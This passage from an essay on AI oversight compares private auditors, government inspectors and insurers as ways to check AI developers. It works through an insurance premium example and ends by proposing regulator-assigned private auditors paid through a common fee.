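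**Private auditors** can combine skills that no single agency has, and competition lets them change their methods faster than a government can change a regulation. Desai's example is a joint offering, with new technical tests every quarter, from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that people question the field's independence and the state of its science. More auditors won't help with the scientific problem if nobody knows how to test for what matters.

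**Government inspectors**, unlike the others, can demand evidence, use classified information about attackers and, with the right law, stop a release. The evaluators' plan to work inside companies borrows from nuclear safety, as Bak-Coleman notes. The US nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at each power plant. The plants' operators pay most of the regulator's costs but don't choose the inspectors, so the inspectors needn't fear not being invited back. The main danger, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows, is that officials with such power may use it without published criteria.

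**Insurers** have a financial reason to find problems, because they pay for the damage. In the 19th century, American boiler insurers employed engineers to inspect the boilers they covered. Suppose an AI developer wants $1 billion of cover and the insurer puts the chance of a total loss at 1% a year. The insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to cover its expected losses. If better monitoring would halve the chance of a loss, the developer could save about $5 million a year, which is enough to pay for a serious audit. No official would have to decide how the monitoring should work.

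The insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, though. Under a $1 billion policy, it would pay the same for a $1 trillion disaster as for a much smaller one, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Insurers also lack the claims history they would need to estimate a 1% chance of disaster. Insurance therefore suits the vendor of a pump agent, whose worst failure might flood some basements, better than the developer of the underlying model. For that developer, the most promising approach combines private expertise with public authority. A regulator would assign private auditors, the companies would pay them through a common fee, and the regulator could read their unredacted reports.
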